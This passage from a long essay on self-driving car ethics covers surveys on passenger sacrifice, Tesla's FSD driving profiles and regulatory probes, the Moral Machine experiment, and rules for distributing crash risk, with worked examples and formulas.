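| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce such sacrifices? | Average agreement below the midpoint in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | How likely would you be to buy a car with and without such a regulation? | Median of 21 with it, 59 without |

Only the first two surveys produced such percentages. The ratings in surveys 3, 5 and 6 are positions on a scale up to 100, so a median of 19 does not mean that 19% of people would buy the car.

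Respondents to the first survey also rated how cars ought to be programmed, from 0 for protecting the passenger at all costs to 100 for minimising deaths. The median was 85, but only 67% expected manufacturers to program cars to minimise deaths. In the third survey, people still judged the sacrifice moral on balance when they imagined a family member in the car, though less so than when they imagined riding alone.

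The gap between approving of a car and wanting to buy it appeared with several different questions, so there is reason to take it seriously, but its size is much less certain. Mechanical Turk workers may not be representative of Americans, and respondents were judging trolley cases, which have none of the uncertainty of a real crash. Bonnefon and colleagues say the answers reflect early public feeling about a new issue and may change. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) also warns against drawing early conclusions from such surveys.

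If people choose cars that protect their passengers over pedestrians, everyone may end up less safe. Suppose everybody in a country rides in a self-driving car and also walks, and each year one car in every million must kill either its only passenger or five pedestrians. The table shows one person's yearly risk of dying in such a crash, in chances per million.

| | All other cars minimise deaths | All other cars protect their passengers |
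|---|---|---|
| Her car minimises deaths | 1 | 6 |
| Her car protects her | 0 | 5 |

Each person lowers her own risk by choosing the car that protects her, whatever other people do. But if everyone chooses this way, everyone's risk is 5 in a million instead of 1 in a million. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly, but everyone ends up worse off than if no one had.

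The philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller expect personal ethics settings to lead to this result. They argue that one mandatory setting that minimises the risk of harm to people in traffic is in everyone's considered interest, even though cars would sometimes sacrifice their own passengers.

Gogoll and Müller's argument depends on how people travel. Someone who travels only by car would have a risk of 1 in a million under the mandatory setting and none if every car protected its passengers, so they cannot persuade him by appealing to his interests alone. They could still say that the setting is fair, perhaps because he would have accepted it behind a veil of ignorance. The prisoner's dilemma shows only that some common setting can be better than free choice, so designers who preferred a different common rule, such as always braking in a straight line, could use much the same argument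 against personal settings.

Bonnefon and colleagues warn that mandatory settings might put people off self-driving cars. In the imaginary country, the setting saves four lives a year per million people. If giving up human driving saves 50 lives a year for every million people who switch, a mandatory setting that deterred a tenth of them would lead to five more deaths per million and prevent fewer than four. The result depends on how many people the setting would deter, and answers to a hypothetical question about buying a car are weak evidence of that.

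*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have neither personal nor mandatory ethics settings. This avoids asking passengers to rank lives, but it leaves the car's priorities to its maker. Contissa and colleagues expect market pressure to push manufacturers towards protecting passengers, because passengers choose which car to buy or rent.

### Driving styles on sale

Drivers can already choose how much risk to impose on others without an ethical knob of this kind, because Tesla lets its owners choose a driving style. Its "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) software steers, brakes and accelerates, but in customers' cars the driver has to supervise it. According to the Chinese news report *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (凤凰网, 2026), Tesla replaced the owner's control over maximum speed in 2025 with five speed profiles, which range from "Sloth" to "Mad Max". Each profile affects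 the car's speed and how often it overtakes and changes lanes.

The profiles let one person accept risks on behalf of others, though they are not settings for choosing whom to hit. An owner who picks a faster style may arrive sooner, but some of the added danger falls on cyclists and pedestrians who had no part in the choice.

Owners do not have full control either. Tesla decides what each profile means and can change it with a software update. Some owners complained that "Standard" was too fast, while others found that even "Mad Max" sometimes drove below the speed limit. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, called a separate speed limit setting an "anti-pattern" and indicated that Tesla has no plans to bring it back. Tesla instead wants FSD to learn the preferences of the people in the car. In Gabriel's terms, that would align the car with the preferences of one group of stakeholders,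 so any protection for the others would have to come from limits that Tesla or the law imposes.

Drivers remain responsible for any fines. TechRadar's *'I wasn't driving. I had Autopilot on'* reports that Colorado police caught a speeding driver who blamed the software. Holding drivers responsible makes some sense while a human supervises, but it makes them answer for a speed they can choose only indirectly.

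American regulators have been examining whether Tesla's self-driving software breaks traffic laws. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after reports of cars running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road, according to Ott, in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. The investigation covers 2.9 million vehicles, and by December the agency was looking into 62 complaints. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reports that NHTSA is also reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis speed in active school zones. The review does not mean the allegation is true. The agency puts the Robotaxi fleet at about 1,000 vehicles.

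A road-safety group in Belgium tested FSD around Brussels and reported that it exceeded the limit in most of the 30-kilometre-an-hour zones it drove through and tried to pass cyclists where this was illegal (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes*). The group is not a regulator, and its results do not show how often the software does this elsewhere. But they concern choices that a passenger in a hurry and a cyclist would make differently.

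### Whether the question is political

Johannes Himmelreich thinks philosophers are asking the wrong question when they ask what morality requires of a car. People reasonably disagree about what is right. Each person can reach a private verdict on a trolley case, but a society needs one arrangement that people with different verdicts can live with. In an interview, Justice Everywhere's *On the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*, he compares the disagreement to the one about abortion and says politics exists to deal with such conflicts. On this view, a solution needs broad social acceptance, which an answer based on one contested moral theory is unlikely to get.

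Keeling agrees that public acceptance is necessary but denies that moral arguments prevent it. The strongest arguments for making theft and murder crimes are partly moral, and most people accept those laws. A moral argument about cars could win similar support.

He also denies that acceptance is sufficient. If it were, people's preferences alone would determine how cars ought to behave, and there would be no further reason to object to the result. Suppose a city has nine motorists for every cyclist and votes to let cars pass cyclists with half a metre to spare. Most people accept the rule, and every vote counted equally. The cyclists can still object that the majority is endangering them to save a few seconds. Keeling would say that this objection has weight even if it never changes the vote. Similarly, if killing is worse than letting die, that is a reason for cars to reflect the difference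 whether or not the public agrees.

Himmelreich could accept this and still ask who may act on it. A reason to think a rule is wrong does not by itself give anyone the authority to overrule it. Engineers who replaced the city's decision with their own moral theory would be imposing their values on others, which Gabriel wants to prevent. But political procedures also depend on morality. In his search for fair principles, Gabriel assumes that people are free and equal, which is itself a moral claim. He also warns against tying AI too closely to present opinion, because whole societies have accepted serious injustices.

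The most plausible position is that moral arguments belong in the public debate and that a legitimate public body should usually make the final decision. This still leaves engineers some discretion. If the city's half-metre is only a minimum, a company that thinks it is too small can program its cars to leave more. The company would have a much weaker case for leaving less than the city requires on the grounds that its own moral theory gives more weight to passengers' time.

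## What surveys of moral preference can contribute

A city that has to set rules for self-driving cars may want to know what the public thinks. In the Moral Machine, the best-known survey on the subject, people chose whom a car should kill when it could not avoid killing somebody. The survey didn't cover passing distances or speed.

### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine was a website that showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car could stay on course or swerve, and somebody would die either way. In one scene, staying on course would kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who were crossing against the signal. Swerving would kill the car's passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors clicked the outcome they preferred. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions, which about 2.3 million people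 in 233 countries and territories had made by December 2017.

Visitors judged 13 scenes per session. Twelve compared groups that differed in one of six ways: species (people or pets), number, age, sex, fitness or social status. These scenes also varied at random in which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The thirteenth scene was entirely random.

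For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated how much it changed a group's chance of survival, averaged over everything else in the scenes. For age, this is

effect = P(spared if young) − P(spared if old)

The effect of age, which is the probability of sparing the younger group minus the probability of sparing the older one, was 0.49. Every age scene made participants choose between the two groups, so the probabilities add up to 1, and participants must have spared the younger group about 75% of the time. The effect of staying on course was only 0.06, so participants preferred it to swerving by about 53% to 47%.

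Participants most strongly preferred to spare people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to favour women, fit people, and people who were crossing legally, and to favour executives over homeless people. Their weakest preference was for staying on course, and their second weakest was for sparing pedestrians over passengers.

These effect sizes depend on how the researchers built the scenes. Awad and colleagues note that if half the scenes had compared similar groups, such as children with other children, the effect of age would have been about half as large. Respondents could not choose by age in those scenes, so including them would pull both probabilities towards 50%. The 0.49 figure therefore describes choices in a particular set of scenes, not how much more a child's life is worth.

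Preferences also varied between countries. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 participants and found three broad groups:

- The Western group includes North America and much of Europe.
- The Eastern group includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its preference for sparing the young was much weaker than elsewhere.
- The Southern group includes Latin America, France and some territories with French links. It had a stronger preference for the young, for women and for fit people, and a weaker one for people over pets.

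All three groups favoured lawful pedestrians to about the same extent. A manufacturer that programmed every car with the worldwide average would still match opinion in some places better than in others.

### From answers to decisions

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that chooses between victims, built from about 18 million comparisons by 1.3 million people in the Moral Machine's data. The program is a last resort for cases in which the car cannot avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle what to do.

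The program begins with a separate model of each voter. It describes an outcome by 23 features, such as the number of girls, the number of dogs and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. The voter's model gives each feature a weight, and the outcome's score is the weighted sum. People do not answer with perfect consistency, so the model treats their choices as partly random:

P(voter prefers A to B) = Φ(score of A − score of B)

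Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, the voter is equally likely to choose either outcome. If A scores one point more than B, she chooses A 84% of the time.

Next, the program averages everyone's weights into one summary model. When a new case arises, it uses the model to work out which outcome would win a vote.

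Suppose there are three voters and two features, the number of adults and the number of children spared. The car can spare either two adults or one child.

| | Weight per adult | Weight per child | Score for sparing two adults | Score for sparing one child | Chance of choosing the adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 84% |
| Ben | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 69% |
| Chloe | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 0.1% |
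| Summary model | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 31% |

Ana and Ben would usually spare the two adults, while Chloe would almost always spare the child. In a vote among the three individual models, the adults would narrowly win, with an average of 51%. But the summary model gives the child a higher score, so the car spares the child. If there were three adults, the summary model would favor them by 3 to 2.5.

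Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the outcome with the highest score in the summary model wins, or at least ties, under any voting rule that meets some mild conditions. The rule must treat all voters alike and all outcomes alike, and gaining support must never hurt an outcome. The car therefore needs to calculate only one score per outcome, which it can do in the moment before a crash, whereas consulting a million separate models would take too long.

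However, the theorem takes the summary model as given, and the example shows that this model can disagree with the individual models behind it. Noothigattu and colleagues compared them on 3,000 cases and found that the summary model agreed with the individual models 98.2% of the time when there were two possible outcomes, and 95.1% of the time when there were ten.

The 98.2% measures how well one set of models agrees with another, not how well either agrees with the voters themselves. The individual models may be poor, because each voter gave only about 14 answers. In a simulation with invented voters whose true preferences were known, 30 answers per voter identified the right winner in 84.3% of cases, and 100 answers did so in 92.4%. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise to cancel out across so many voters.

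Averaging weights also gives more influence to voters who answer more consistently, because their weights are larger. Suppose Ana still counts every life equally, but answers so consistently that her weights are 3 and 3 instead of 1 and 1. The summary model then gives the two adults 3.33 and the child 3.17, so the car spares the adults. The car's decision has changed even though Ana's view of what matters is the same. It's hard to see why somebody who applies a simple rule without hesitation should have more say than somebody who finds the cases difficult.

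Averaging people's preferences may also mean that a minority never gets its way. If 60% of voters give some feature a weight of 1 and the other 40% give it a weight of −1, the average is 0.2, and the majority wins every case decided by that feature, not just 60% of them. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) raises this worry in its title. Ordinary majority voting has the same problem, but a legislature can limit it by giving minorities rights that no vote overrides.

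### Choosing at the wheel

In 2017, Leon Sütfeld and colleagues studied moral choices in a setting closer to driving than clicking on a cartoon. They put 105 people at the wheel of a virtual car and made them choose which of two obstacles to hit, using objects, animals and people as the obstacles. A model that placed all the obstacles on one scale of value predicted the choices well. Participants chose less consistently when they had one second to decide than when they had four. The researchers saw this as an argument for letting software decide, since designers can settle its policy in advance.

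Faulhaber and colleagues ran a similar study with 189 people in 2018. They varied the number and ages of the pedestrians, put some of them on pavements, and included cases in which drivers could sacrifice themselves. Participants mostly spared the larger number of people.

Virtual reality makes the choice more vivid, but these studies still forced people to hit somebody. The effect of time pressure also suggests designers should be wary of copying what drivers do in emergencies. If a driver chooses differently with three more seconds to think, the slower choice is probably better evidence of what she values.

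### Forced choices and equal treatment

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, object that the Moral Machine made people look more willing to discriminate than they are. Respondents who thought a car should ignore age and wealth had no option to say so, and had to choose which group would die. When Bigman and Gray added an option to treat people equally, most respondents chose it.

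Awad and colleagues had pointed out in their original article that participants could follow a simple rule, such as always letting the car go straight on. This would have treated everyone equally. It is a partial reply, since participants had to think of such a rule while the website was drawing their attention to who was in each group. Indifferent participants could also have chosen at random, and if everybody had done so, the effect of age would have been close to zero. It was 0.49, so many people do take age into account when they have to choose.

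Both findings can be true because they concern different questions. A person might save a child rather than a pensioner in a single case and still not want companies to build cars that rank people by age. Similarly, many of us would understand a rescuer who went to the child first but might object to a fire service with a written policy of saving pensioners last. A car's software is more like the written policy, so the question about equal treatment seems closer to the one designers face. It is also the one addressed in German law, although the law's ban on weighing personal characteristics still leaves several policies open.

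### Who answered, and what they were asked

Participants in the Moral Machine chose to take part. Of those who filled in its optional survey, only 27% were women, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. A large sample reduces random error, but it doesn't make the participants typical. The countries compared had between 101 and 448,125 participants each, so some national results are far more precise than others.

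Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the US population in age, sex, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the weak preference between pedestrians and passengers. This makes it less likely that the main preferences merely reflect who took part, but it can't rule this out, because people who seek out a game about deadly crashes may differ from their neighbours in ways these traits do not capture. Awad and colleagues also found that people in culturally similar countries gave similar answers, which would be surprising if they had clicked carelessly.

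The scenes also left out uncertainty about who was a child, who was an executive and who would die. Awad and colleagues concede that this certainty is technologically unrealistic, but say it was necessary to keep the project manageable. Someone who would save one child rather than two adults when all the deaths were certain might choose differently if there were a 30% chance that the "child" was a short adult.

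Opinions may change too. In the manuscript of their article, Awad and colleagues say that they surveyed people before self-driving cars were on the road and facing such dilemmas, and that people may think differently once there are identifiable victims. The data are now almost nine years old, and driverless taxis carry passengers in many cities, so the same questions might get different answers today.

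Some recent research uses more realistic scenes. For *ScenicRules*, for example, people judged sample paths. Judgements like these are more useful for everyday driving choices because people see what the car would do in traffic, not only who would die.

### Asking language models

Researchers have also put these dilemmas to large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. This matters for cars because some experimental driving systems now contain such models. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 versions of various models on up to 10,000 Moral Machine scenes each. He calculated the same nine effects for each model as Awad and colleagues had for people, and then measured how far apart the two sets were:

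*D* = √[(*m*₁ − *h*₁)² + … + (*m*₉ − *h*₉)²]

Each *m* is the model's effect for one factor, and the matching *h* is the human average. A distance of zero would mean that each factor had the same effect for the model as for the average person.

Larger models were closer to people. The distance was about 21% smaller for a model with ten times as many parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. Size accounted for only about half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to people, especially among the smaller models. Nearly all the models dated from 2024 and 2025, so the results do not cover the newest ones.

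Takemoto describes the smaller distance as better moral judgement, and explains that correctness here means agreement with human preferences. This definition is questionable. Suppose the human effect for social status is 0.3, in favour of executives over homeless people. A model that matches all nine human effects has a distance of zero. An otherwise identical model with no status effect has a distance of 0.3, so it counts as worse. Yet most people would probably say, on reflection, that the second model has better values.

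The worldwide average also leaves out differences between countries. A model could match it exactly and still differ from opinion in Japan about age and in Colombia about pets.

Other studies vary how they pose the question. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) adapts dilemmas from Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys, varying whether the model imagines itself or other people in the car and whether family members or coworkers are involved. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) examines how agreement depends on the persona a model adopts. A model's score is therefore best read as a result for one set of instructions rather than a fixed fact about its values.

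A model that gave excellent answers in these tests might still drive badly, because it receives a description of who will die, whereas a car has to determine from its sensors whether anyone is in danger.

### From preference to rightness

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) reports that Edmond Awad described the original purpose of the Moral Machine experiment as purely descriptive. He and two colleagues from the experiment also helped write the proposal for a voting-based system that uses the same data to decide what a car should do. But the finding that most people would spare the child implies that the car should spare the child only if cars should do what most people would choose. That premise is a moral claim, which the survey did not test.

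Noothigattu and colleagues defend using surveys of moral preference on practical grounds. They think that if nobody can specify the correct ethical principles, designers should use an approximation that society accepts. Philosophers have argued about these principles for centuries without agreeing, and a car in a dilemma has to do something.

But their own discussion shows why voting alone cannot settle how a car should choose. They ask whether a car should take gender and profession into account when deciding who lives. If it should not, someone has to remove those features before the program learns from the votes. The votes cannot justify removing them, since participants did favour some groups over others. Whoever removes them is relying on a moral judgement that they trust more than the survey.

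Another defence is that a group may judge better than its members. Noothigattu and colleagues quote a suggestion by Vincent Conitzer and others that individual moral mistakes could cancel out when a system combines many views. For example, if three people each have a 70% chance of being right about a question with two answers, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. With more people, the figure approaches 100%.

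The argument fails if people share the same bias. Awad and colleagues found that participants from countries with more economic inequality showed a stronger preference for sparing people of higher status. They suggest that regularly encountering inequality may influence people's moral preferences. If so, adding voters from an unequal country would only make the estimate of their bias more precise. The argument also assumes that a right answer exists, which is in tension with using votes because no such answer is available.

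Public acceptance gives designers a better reason to pay attention to surveys. Awad and colleagues argue that even a solution all ethicists agreed on would be useless if the public rejected it and kept driving themselves. They do not conclude that policymakers should obey public opinion. They say a government may decide to give children no special status, but should be ready to explain why and to face a backlash when a car kills a child.

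### What designers can infer

A designer should not take the numbers for a cost function directly from a survey, because how often people prefer one option does not show how much more they value it. If participants spare the younger group three times as often as the older one, it does not follow that the penalty for hitting a child should be three times as high. Noothigattu and colleagues make this point about a study of kidney donation: if people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, that does not mean the young patient's life is worth nine times as much. If everybody thought a child's life was worth 1% more than an adult's, everybody might choose the child, and the survey would show an overwhelming preference based on a tiny difference in value.

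Designers can learn from surveys of moral preference without treating the majority's answer as correct. A survey can show which policies are likely to cause outrage, and where. It can also reveal considerations the designers had missed, or show that people who agree on a general principle disagree about a particular case.

Designers would learn more by asking about choices that cars actually make. They could show people a car behind a cyclist and ask how long it should wait before passing with only a metre to spare. They could state the risk and let people reject the options. They could also choose participants who understand the situation. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a project with a Pittsburgh food charity in which a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff compared ways of allocating donated food. Many answered up to 100 questions, and models built from the answers predicted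 their choices about 90% of the time.

For the car behind the cyclist, the equivalent group would include cyclists, passengers and other drivers. If the cyclists wanted the car to wait a minute and the passengers wanted ten seconds, the designers would know how far apart they were. Averaging the answers would give 35 seconds, but would assume that a passenger's wish to save time should count as much as a cyclist's wish not to be hit.

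## Choosing a rule for distributing harm and risk

Designers could combine the interests of cyclists and passengers by averaging their answers, or they could choose another rule. They also need a rule for comparing actions that endanger different people. The published proposals differ on what a car should do, even given the same probabilities.

An invented example shows the disagreement. A pedestrian steps out in front of a self-driving car carrying one passenger, while a cyclist rides nearby. The car can brake in its lane, steer into a barrier or steer towards the cyclist. The table gives each person's chance of dying.

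| Action | Pedestrian | Passenger | Cyclist | Total | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Steer into the barrier | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Steer towards the cyclist | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

If the car minimises expected deaths, it hits the barrier, because 0.18 is the smallest total. If it minimises the highest risk to any one person, it steers towards the cyclist, since nobody then faces a risk above 0.09. If it puts its passenger first, it brakes.

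### Minimising expected harm

Minimising expected harm applies the expected-utility formula but counts only harm to people. The car adds up everyone's expected harm under each action and chooses the action with the lowest total. The "Total" column shows these sums for the example, where death is the only harm and counts as 1.

This rule counts everyone's life equally, and you can argue for it without being a utilitarian. Suppose you knew that you would be one of the three people and were equally likely to be any of them. Your chance of dying would be 7% if the car braked, 6% if it hit the barrier and 6.3% if it steered towards the cyclist, so you would choose the barrier out of self-interest.

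The main difficulty with minimizing total harm is that it ignores how the harm is spread. Six people who each have a 3% chance of dying count the same as one person with an 18% chance. The rule can also repeatedly direct harm at the same group. Goodall points out that a car forced to hit one of two others would hit the one with the higher safety rating, and he thinks most people would consider this unfair.

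### Protecting the person at greatest risk

Derek Leben, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, proposed in 2017 that the car should do as well as it can for whoever would be worst off. He based the rule on John Rawls's view that people behind a veil of ignorance would want the worst position in society to be as good as possible. A blog post, Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), sets out the procedure. The car estimates everyone's chance of survival under each action, finds the lowest of these chances for each action, and takes the action whose lowest chance is highest:

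choose *a* to maximise min(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ)

Here each *s* is one person's chance of surviving if the car does *a*. In the invented example, the lowest chances are 80% for braking, 84% for the barrier and 91% for steering towards the cyclist, so the car steers towards the cyclist.

If two actions tie, the car removes the tied values and compares the ones that remain. If it still finds no difference, it chooses at random. How it removes the tied values can change the decision. Suppose it must hit either one pedestrian or five, and anyone it hits has a 5% chance of surviving, while anyone it misses has a 99% chance. If the car removes a single 5% from each side, four more remain on the side with five victims, so it spares the five. If it removes every 5% at once, only 99% chances remain on both sides, so it chooses at random.

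Leben's rule can also allow many deaths to raise the lowest chance of survival slightly. In the blog's example, a car can slow down and hit four pedestrians, leaving each with a 5% chance of survival, or swerve into a wall, leaving its passenger with a 1% chance. In either case, everyone else has a 99% chance. Under the rule, the car hits the pedestrians, because the lowest chance is then 5% rather than 1%. This leads to 3.8 expected deaths instead of about one. If the 5% and the 1% were swapped, the car would swerve.

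According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Leben has two replies. The first is that someone who really did not know which person she would be might favour the rule. The second is that every moral rule has counterintuitive results if people follow it consistently. This second reply is weak, because some results are much harder to accept than others, and here almost three additional people die for a difference of four percentage points.

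The first reply depends on how people behind the veil would reason, and *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Keeling, 2018) gives reasons to doubt it. Rawls's theory distributes primary goods, the things anybody would want whatever their plans. Survival is one of them, but the people behind Leben's veil are choosing between gambles, and it isn't obvious that a *probability* of survival is a primary good.

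Keeling's argument also uses the Archimedean property, a standard axiom about gambles. If you prefer a good outcome to a middling one, and the middling one to a terrible one, there must be some chance of the terrible outcome small enough that you would risk it for the good one rather than settle for the middling one. People accept such chances when they cross a road to buy coffee. A person who considered only the worst position would never accept one, however small it was. Leben gives the people behind the veil an equal chance of being each person affected. They could therefore do the same calculation that favoured the barrier, and it is unclear why they should ignore the result.

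Leben's rule is more persuasive as a claim about what the car's designers can justify to each person. Contractualists compare individual complaints, and a passenger who faces a 16% chance of death has a stronger complaint than a cyclist who faces a 9% chance. But the cyclist can also object that she was in no danger until the car steered towards her, and that complaint doesn't depend on the size of her risk.

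### Ruling out some actions

A constraint against shifting danger to an uninvolved person would protect the cyclist. Under one version, the car may not raise such a person's risk above what it would be if the car braked in its lane. Braking poses no risk to the cyclist, so the constraint rules out steering towards her.

The reasoning resembles Keeling's view that harming someone is morally different from allowing harm. The German ethics commission's ninth rule and the principles of D'Amato and colleagues contain similar constraints.

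In the example, the constraint leaves two actions, so designers need a second rule to choose between them. Minimising the total and protecting the worst-off person now both select the barrier, while putting the passenger first still selects braking. Designers also have to decide who counts as uninvolved. If the pedestrian ran out without looking, the passenger might claim to have had as little to do with the danger as the cyclist did. If that is right, the constraint would exclude the barrier too. A reasonable reply is that the passenger chose to travel in the vehicle that is about to hit someone, though this seems harder to say of a child in the back seat.

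A strict version would also forbid too much, because nearly any change of direction slightly increases somebody's risk. If steering away from the pedestrian gave the cyclist a one-in-a-million chance of dying, few people would think the car had to stay on course. Designers can exempt very small shifts in risk, but then they have to set a threshold.

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, try to derive constraints from consistency. They test action plans, which state both an act and the agent's reasons for it. For a self-driving car, the agent is the designer of the software. If *C* stands for the reasons and *A* for the act, agent *a*'s plan passes the generalisation test only if

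◇ₐ P(∀*x*(*C*(*x*) ⇒ₓ *A*(*x*)) ∧ *C*(*a*) ∧ *A*(*a*))

The symbol ◇ₐ means that *a* can rationally believe what follows, and P means that what follows is physically possible. The arrow means that an agent takes the reasons to justify the act. The formula therefore requires that *a* can rationally believe everyone could adopt the same plan while *a*'s reasons still applied and *a* still acted on them.

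Suppose a designer programs a self-driving ambulance to use its siren whenever this would save time, even without an emergency. If every ambulance did this, other drivers would probably start ignoring sirens, and the plan would fail because sirens would no longer save any time. A survey of drivers could show whether they would ignore the sirens.

A separate test requires respect for autonomy. Without informed consent, an agent may not adopt a plan that he must rationally believe is incompatible with someone else's ethical plans. In one example, a pedestrian dashes in front of a car while another car follows closely. If the first car doesn't brake, it is certain to kill or seriously injure her, which would be incompatible with her plans. Braking might cause a rear-end crash, but the driver behind might escape unhurt, so the car must brake.

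From the plans that pass both tests, the agent must choose one that he can rationally believe will maximise expected utility. Local customs can affect this choice. Pushing into traffic from a side street may be safe enough where drivers expect it, but elsewhere it may cause a crash, so a car should wait for a gap. Kim and colleagues treat the custom as a fact that affects the danger, without assuming that what drivers usually do is right.

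The problem with the autonomy test is that it depends on whether an injury is certain, not on how likely it is. In the invented example, all three people might survive any of the actions, so the test as stated rules out none of the actions, and the car hits the barrier because that has the smallest total. The test would not protect the cyclist even if her chance of dying were 90%. Kim and colleagues say that a complete account would be more complicated, partly because people can consent to a risk. They also allow that Rawls's rule might be a better way to take everyone's utility into account. In this example, that rule would send the car towards the cyclist.

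### Special claims on the car

A passenger might expect her car to act on her behalf and give her some priority. People often have special duties to those who rely on them, which supports this expectation. But giving her complete priority is hard to defend. In the example, braking instead of steering towards the cyclist lowers the passenger's risk by four percentage points but raises the pedestrian's by 15.

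*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) describes the Ethical Valence Theory, a way to give passengers limited priority. In this theory, everyone near the car has a claim not to be harmed, and the claim is stronger when the likely injury is worse. Each person also has a valence, a rating based on who they are that is meant to reflect what the public finds acceptable. A "moral profile" determines how the car combines claims and valences.

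One of their profiles, the risk-averse altruist, protects the person with the highest valence unless this puts the passenger at severe risk. Another, the threshold egoist, protects the passenger unless this puts someone with a higher valence at severe risk. Suppose the pedestrian has the highest valence, followed by the cyclist and then the passenger. The car's choice now depends on which risks count as severe:

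| Profile | Severe means above 10% | Severe means above 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse altruist | Steer towards the cyclist | Steer into the barrier |
| Threshold egoist | Steer towards the cyclist | Brake in lane |

With the 10% threshold, the altruist cannot use the barrier and the egoist cannot brake, so both choose the same action. With the 25% threshold, each can do what is best for the person it favours. A designer who chose "altruist" without looking at the threshold would not know what the car would do.

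The theory's main difficulty is deciding what may affect a person's valence. In principle, age, occupation and income all could. Evans and colleagues note that the German commission's rule against using personal features would leave only broad categories, such as cyclists and pedestrians. Age could also count twice, because a society may care more about some age groups and older people are more likely to die in a crash. Evans and colleagues call their work a "what if" study and endorse no particular profile.

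Their procedure starts only when every available action would endanger someone or break a traffic rule. It therefore gives no guidance on how long to wait behind a cyclist when waiting is safe and legal.

### A planner that combines five principles

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) applies ethical principles to all driving. At each step, the planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each path creates for each road user. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity, then takes the best-scoring path from the highest level available.

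Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. A neural network predicts where other people are likely to go, and this gives the probability. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and represents the chance of a serious injury, which the researchers estimated from American crash records. It depends on how abruptly the crash changes a person's speed. If road users A and B collide, the change for A is

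Δ*v* = *m*_B / (*m*_A + *m*_B) × √(*v*_A² + *v*_B² − 2*v*_A*v*_B cos α)

Here the *m*'s are masses, the *v*'s are speeds and α is the angle between their directions. If a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary pedestrian who weighs 75 kilograms, her speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. The planner then calculates the harm:

*H* = 1 / (1 + e^(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*_area))

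The *c*'s are constants fitted to the crash records, and *c*_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the formula separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people, such as cyclists. They left out age, sex and property damage. They also declined to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury.

The first of their five principles is a maximum acceptable risk. The car may exceed it only if every alternative is worse in the ranking of validity levels. For example, if overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed the limit and the car can stay behind them, it must do so. As long as some path is valid, the cost function adds up risk, travel time and comfort. Otherwise it includes only risk.

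The other four principles determine how the planner scores risk:

*J*_Risk = *w*_B*J*_B + *w*_E*J*_E + *w*_M*J*_M − *w*_B*J*_R

| Term | Aim | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| *J*_B | Reduce overall risk | Average of everyone's risk |
| *J*_E | Treat people equally | Average difference in risk between two people |
| *J*_M | Protect the worst-off | Greatest possible harm to anyone, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1 |
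| *J*_R | Take responsibility into account | Each person's risk multiplied by their responsibility *r*, then summed |

Each *w* is a weight. Responsibility, *r*, runs from 0 to just under 1, and a higher *r* makes a person's risk count less. Someone who breaks a traffic rule gets a higher *r*, and so does someone in a heavy vehicle, because the vehicle brings more danger onto the road. Geisslinger and colleagues keep *r* below 1 so that everyone's risk still counts.

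For this to work, *J*_R has to be an average, like *J*_B, but the 2022 formula leaves out the division by the number of road users. With three road users, a planner that followed the formula literally could improve its score by increasing the risk to anyone whose *r* was above a third.

The invented example shows what equal weights imply. Suppose that nobody is responsible for the danger, and that the worst possible crash is fatal whatever the car does, so *J*_M is the same for every action. Only the average risk and the inequality then make a difference:

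| Action | *J*_B | *J*_E | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.070 | 0.133 | 0.203 |
| Steer into the barrier | 0.060 | 0.107 | 0.167 |
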